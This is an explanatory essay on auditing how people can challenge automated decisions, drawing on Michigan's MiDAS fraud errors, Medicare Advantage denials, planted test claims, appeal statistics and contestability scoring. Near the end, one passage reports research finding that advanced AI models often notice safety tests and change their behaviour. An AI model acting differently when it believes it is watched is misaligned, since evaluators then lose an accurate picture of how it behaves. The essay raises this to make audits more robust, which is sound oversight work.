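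Michigan's unemployment agency could have learned from appeals that its automated system, MiDAS, was wrongly accusing people of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a state audit, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. The agency's director nevertheless testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS. The agency's head of policy said he had advised against the automatic fraud rules, though it isn't clear whether he told her or her predecessor. The director switched off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

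Compensation took much longer. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that in February 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit backed by a trade union and a legal centre. The next day the agency took another $196.36 from the wages of Jason Doss, who denied any fraud and had by then lost more than $14,000.

Broe and Bauserman sued in the state courts. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let their claims proceed but limited the class action to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The 2015 cutoff denied a share to some people who had already lost an appeal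 because they missed a deadline.

In the federal case, the appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity in 2023. The four remaining claimants had received questionnaires, notices and several levels of appeal before the agency took any money, and no earlier ruling clearly established that this was inadequate. The lower court had found that the forms didn't tell people what the agency suspected them of, but the appeals court granted immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional.

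### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

In Michigan, appeals and the state's own review produced nearly the same results, but other systems may be quite different. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide US Medicare benefits, require advance approval for many treatments. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that insurers decided nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and wholly or partly denied about 4.1 million. Patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of the denials, leaving roughly 3.6 million unchallenged. About 81% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

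KFF's figures combine denials determined by software with other denials, and insurers use software to different extents. The success rate of appeals also doesn't mean that 81% of denials were wrong. Doctors have the most reason to appeal when they expect to win, and an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document.

A random sample of denials gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a review of a sample of denials that 15 large insurers had made in one week of 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. The 81% figure from appeals covers a different period, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is a good reason not to estimate errors from appeals alone. Even at 13%, the 3.6 million unchallenged denials would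 include nearly half a million mistakes.

### A test for each release

Landau and colleagues recommend using realistic cases to stress-test the process for challenging decisions before a system goes into use, and again after any non-trivial change. The housing-benefit agency can do this by deliberately making wrong decisions and following each one through the challenge process to its outcome.

With the tribunal's permission, 20 testers apply for housing benefit under invented identities. Each would qualify on the facts, but the test team plants one error in each file, such as the wages of a partner who has moved out, so that the software refuses the claim. The agency first runs these cases on a copy of the system, which is enough to check letters, deadlines and payments. It then repeats them in the month after release, with staff who don't know which cases are tests. Landau and colleagues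 say nobody in a test should end up worse off than under the old system, so the testers shouldn't be real applicants waiting for rent money.

| Condition of challenge | What the tester does | The release fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Waits for the refusal without logging in to look for it | No letter arrives, or the letter doesn't mention appeals |
| Reasons | Shows the letter to a housing adviser | The adviser can't tell which fact to dispute |
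| Records | Asks for the decision record | The record is late or omits the partner's wages |
| Timely, affordable access | Appeals by phone on day 29 | The agency charges a fee, loses the appeal or calls it late |
| Known standard | Asks which rule version applied | Staff can't produce it |
| Independent reviewer | Sends proof that the partner has left | The reviewer ignores the proof or can't change the result |
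| Remedy | Waits for the money | The payment doesn't go back to the date of the refusal |

One test claimant who never logged in would probably have exposed Michigan's fault within weeks. At least one of the planted errors should also involve a fact that the form has no box for, because Landau and colleagues argue that people must be able to raise anything relevant to the legal standard, even if the software doesn't consider it. Most test cases can end when the agency concedes, but a few should go to a hearing. Five hearings at £400 each would cost £2,000.

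Twenty successes in a row don't prove much. Even if 14% of such challenges failed, a run of 20 successes would still happen about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Sixty successes in a row would lower this upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to about 5%.

The agency should also pick ten real refusals from the past year, made under different versions of its rules, and try to reproduce each one from the stored record. Both the result and the reasons have to match the original. If they don't, the record is incomplete or the agency has lost part of the old version, and it should find out which before it retires another version.

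The next test checks permissions. A tester logs in to the copy of the system through each software account, including those of the threshold-tuning program and any AI agent, and tries to shorten the appeal deadline, edit the refusal letter, delete a log and redirect an appeal. The system should block and record every attempt. Former employees' accounts need the same check. McClallen reported in the Michigan Star that a later audit found the Michigan agency hadn't closed MiDAS access in time for 42 of the 61 former employees in its sample.

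After the release, the agency tracks four figures:

- Notice delivery is the share of refused applicants who know about the refusal and the deadline. The agency can phone 50 of them at random, since counting the messages it sent won't show who read them.
- The appeal rate is the number of appeals divided by the number of refusals they could have come from, which for June's appeals means mostly refusals from May and June.
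- Time to outcome runs from the refusal to the payment or the final rejection. It has to include cases still waiting, because an average over closed cases looks short when the slow ones are stuck in a backlog.
- The reversal rate is the share of appeals after which the applicant gets a better result, including cases the agency concedes before a hearing.

The agency should compare these figures for people who apply by phone, on paper and in other languages. A new login page could halve appeals from people without a computer and barely change the total number of appeals.

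### When appeals fall from 120 to 84

Suppose the agency redesigns its website. It normally receives 120 appeals a month, and in the first full month afterwards it receives 84. The drop might be chance. If a large number of people each have a small, independent probability of appealing, the monthly count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean:

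(120 − 84) / √120 = 36 / 10.95 ≈ 3.3

A count at least 3.3 standard deviations below the mean would occur by chance about once in 3,000 months. Real appeal counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, because people don't appeal fully independently. For example, one advice centre closing for August could remove 20 appeals. If the agency's past counts have twice the predicted variance, the standard deviation is 15.5 and the drop is only 2.3 standard deviations, which still deserves an investigation.

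Small drops in appeals are harder to detect. A 10% drop, to 108 appeals, is only 1.1 standard deviations in one month. Over a year, the same drop would mean 144 fewer appeals than the expected 1,440, or 3.8 standard deviations, but by then hundreds of people may have missed their deadlines.

The agency should first count its refusals. If it refused 1,400 people instead of 2,000, then 84 appeals is the usual 6%. If it still refused 2,000 because more people applied, the appeal rate fell. The redesign may have led to better decisions, so that fewer people had reason to appeal, or it may have stopped people from appealing.

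The reversal rate can't always settle this. Before the redesign, 48 of the 120 appeals succeeded and 72 failed. Suppose an earlier audit also found that 10% of the 1,880 refusals nobody appealed were wrong, which is 188 people. Several different changes could then produce 84 appeals:

| What the redesign did | Successful appeals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals among the 1,916 that nobody appealed |
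| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevented three-quarters of wrong refusals | 12 | 14% | 47, or 2.5% |
| Explained refusals better, so fewer people with weak cases appealed | 48 | 57% | 188, or 9.8% |
| Blocked people regardless of the strength of their case | 34 | 40% | 202, or 10.5% |
| Blocked only people with strong cases | 12 | 14% | 224, or 11.7% |

The first and last rows have the same number of appeals and the same reversal rate, although one describes a great improvement and the other a serious failure. The difference shows only in the refusals that nobody appealed, so the agency has to draw a random sample of those refusals and decide each case afresh.

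It needs a sample from before the redesign and another from after it. For a comparison of two shares, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the size of each sample is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish 10% from 2.5%, the agency needs 160 refusals in each sample. At an hour each, the 320 refusals would take one official between eight and nine weeks. To detect a smaller improvement, from 10% to 5%, the agency would need 432 refusals in each sample.

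If the auditors find 16 wrong refusals in the earlier sample and 17 in the later one, better decisions are very unlikely to explain the drop in appeals. Clearer letters could still explain it, so the agency should look at the reversal rate again and ask people in the second sample why they didn't appeal. It should pay everyone it wrongly refused in either sample.

The auditors have to contact applicants as well as read their files, because a file that wrongly lists a partner will support the refusal. Some people won't answer, and those who couldn't use the website may be the hardest to reach. If 120 of the 160 answer and 12 of them were wrongly refused, the error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 7.5%, if the other 40 were all correctly refused, to 32.5%, if they were all wrongly refused. Further calls and home visits may narrow that range more than a larger sample would.

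### Checklists and scores

Landau and colleagues offer a checklist of recommendations and don't combine them into a score. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a single number between 0 and 1, the Contestability Assessment Score. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. One of the paper's examples is hospital software that looks for disease in chest X-rays:

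| Property | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
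| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

In this example, clinicians can challenge a diagnosis but patients can't, yet the software scores more than half marks. Under these weights, even a system that nobody could contest could score 0.81, with zero for openness and ease but full marks elsewhere.

The questionnaire is more useful than the total score. It has ten practical questions about ease of contestation, such as whether a challenge is free, whether it has a timetable and whether people can see how often past challenges succeeded. But each answer adds only 0.007 to the total, so a fee like the one that cut British employment tribunal claims by about two-thirds would barely change the score, while replacing a model that needs separate explanations with one that is explainable by design would add 0.15.

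Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they let users change the weights as long as explainability keeps the largest. Changing the weights wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that a high rating for one property can offset the absence of another. For example, an excellent audit trail doesn't help an applicant who never receives the refusal letter. The agency should therefore require a pass on each of the seven conditions and report the weakest result. The paper's formal definition of contestability is closer to this approach because it includes the success rate of the least successful group, but the score omits that rate. Success rates also need careful interpretation, since an agency that rarely makes mistakes should lose few appeals.

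Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades AI governance arrangements separately on six dimensions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. One dimension, taken from Pettit's idea of non-domination, is whether affected people can in practice challenge, review and override decisions. An arrangement is strained if it partly meets the requirement but has faults that existing mechanisms can't fix without reform. It is failing if it doesn't meet the core requirement and has no working mechanism for doing so. Rost rates the use of risk scores in American criminal sentencing as strained, because defendants can't inspect the algorithm and can contest its inputs only through a general appeal.

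This scale suits a legislator comparing whole regimes, but it is too coarse to show a fall from 120 appeals to 84. As Rost points out, all the grades are one person's judgement. They also depend on the evidence that person has seen. Someone who read Michigan's five stages of appeal might have called them adequate, but would have chosen a much lower grade after following Broe's case.

### Who runs the tests, and how targets go wrong

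The agency's own developers should test constantly, because they can fix faults fastest. But someone who doesn't answer to the director, such as a public auditor, should control the test a release must pass before it goes ahead. Rost describes arrangements in which the organisation under review designs the evaluation, runs it and interprets the results, and argues that disclosure can't repair them because nobody independent of the organisation is involved. The auditor should choose the planted errors and the random samples, and send the results to the tribunal as well as the director.

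The auditor also needs the power to stop a release. Michigan's head of policy could only make recommendations. Landau and colleagues want every system to have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automated decisions if people can't contest them well enough. They admit that stopping is very hard after heavy spending on development, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the people who spent the money. For small lenders, an industry ombudsman could run the test.

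Managers who have to meet a target may find ways to improve the figure without helping anyone. Suppose the director promises a reversal rate below 30%. The agency could concede 30 of the 48 strong appeals before their hearings and count only the remaining 90, of which 18 succeed. Its published rate would fall to 20%, although it made the same number of mistakes as before.

Other figures are just as easy to distort. An agency could count notices as delivered once it uploads them to online accounts, which would have made Michigan's record look excellent. If the hearings office there had measured its speed by when cases left the office, it could have counted Bauserman's as finished on the day it sent the file back to the agency. Staff could meet a target for the number of appeals by encouraging people with hopeless cases to appeal.

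Staff may also learn to recognise the test cases. If all 20 testers have new email addresses and live in the same postcode, a clerk will soon notice and handle their appeals with unusual care. Some software might too. Rost cites research in which advanced general-purpose AI models often detected that they were being tested for safety and changed their behaviour. A program that compares income with a limit can't do this, but an agency that uses a language model to draft reasons or sort appeals should make its test cases look ordinary.

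The random audit is harder for the agency to prepare for, because the auditor picks real refusals after the agency has made them. But if the agency supplied the list to sample from, it could still influence the result, for example by leaving out everyone whose refusal it had labelled a "provisional assessment". So the auditor should draw the sample from everyone who applied and didn't get the full benefit, and check the total against the bank's record of payments.
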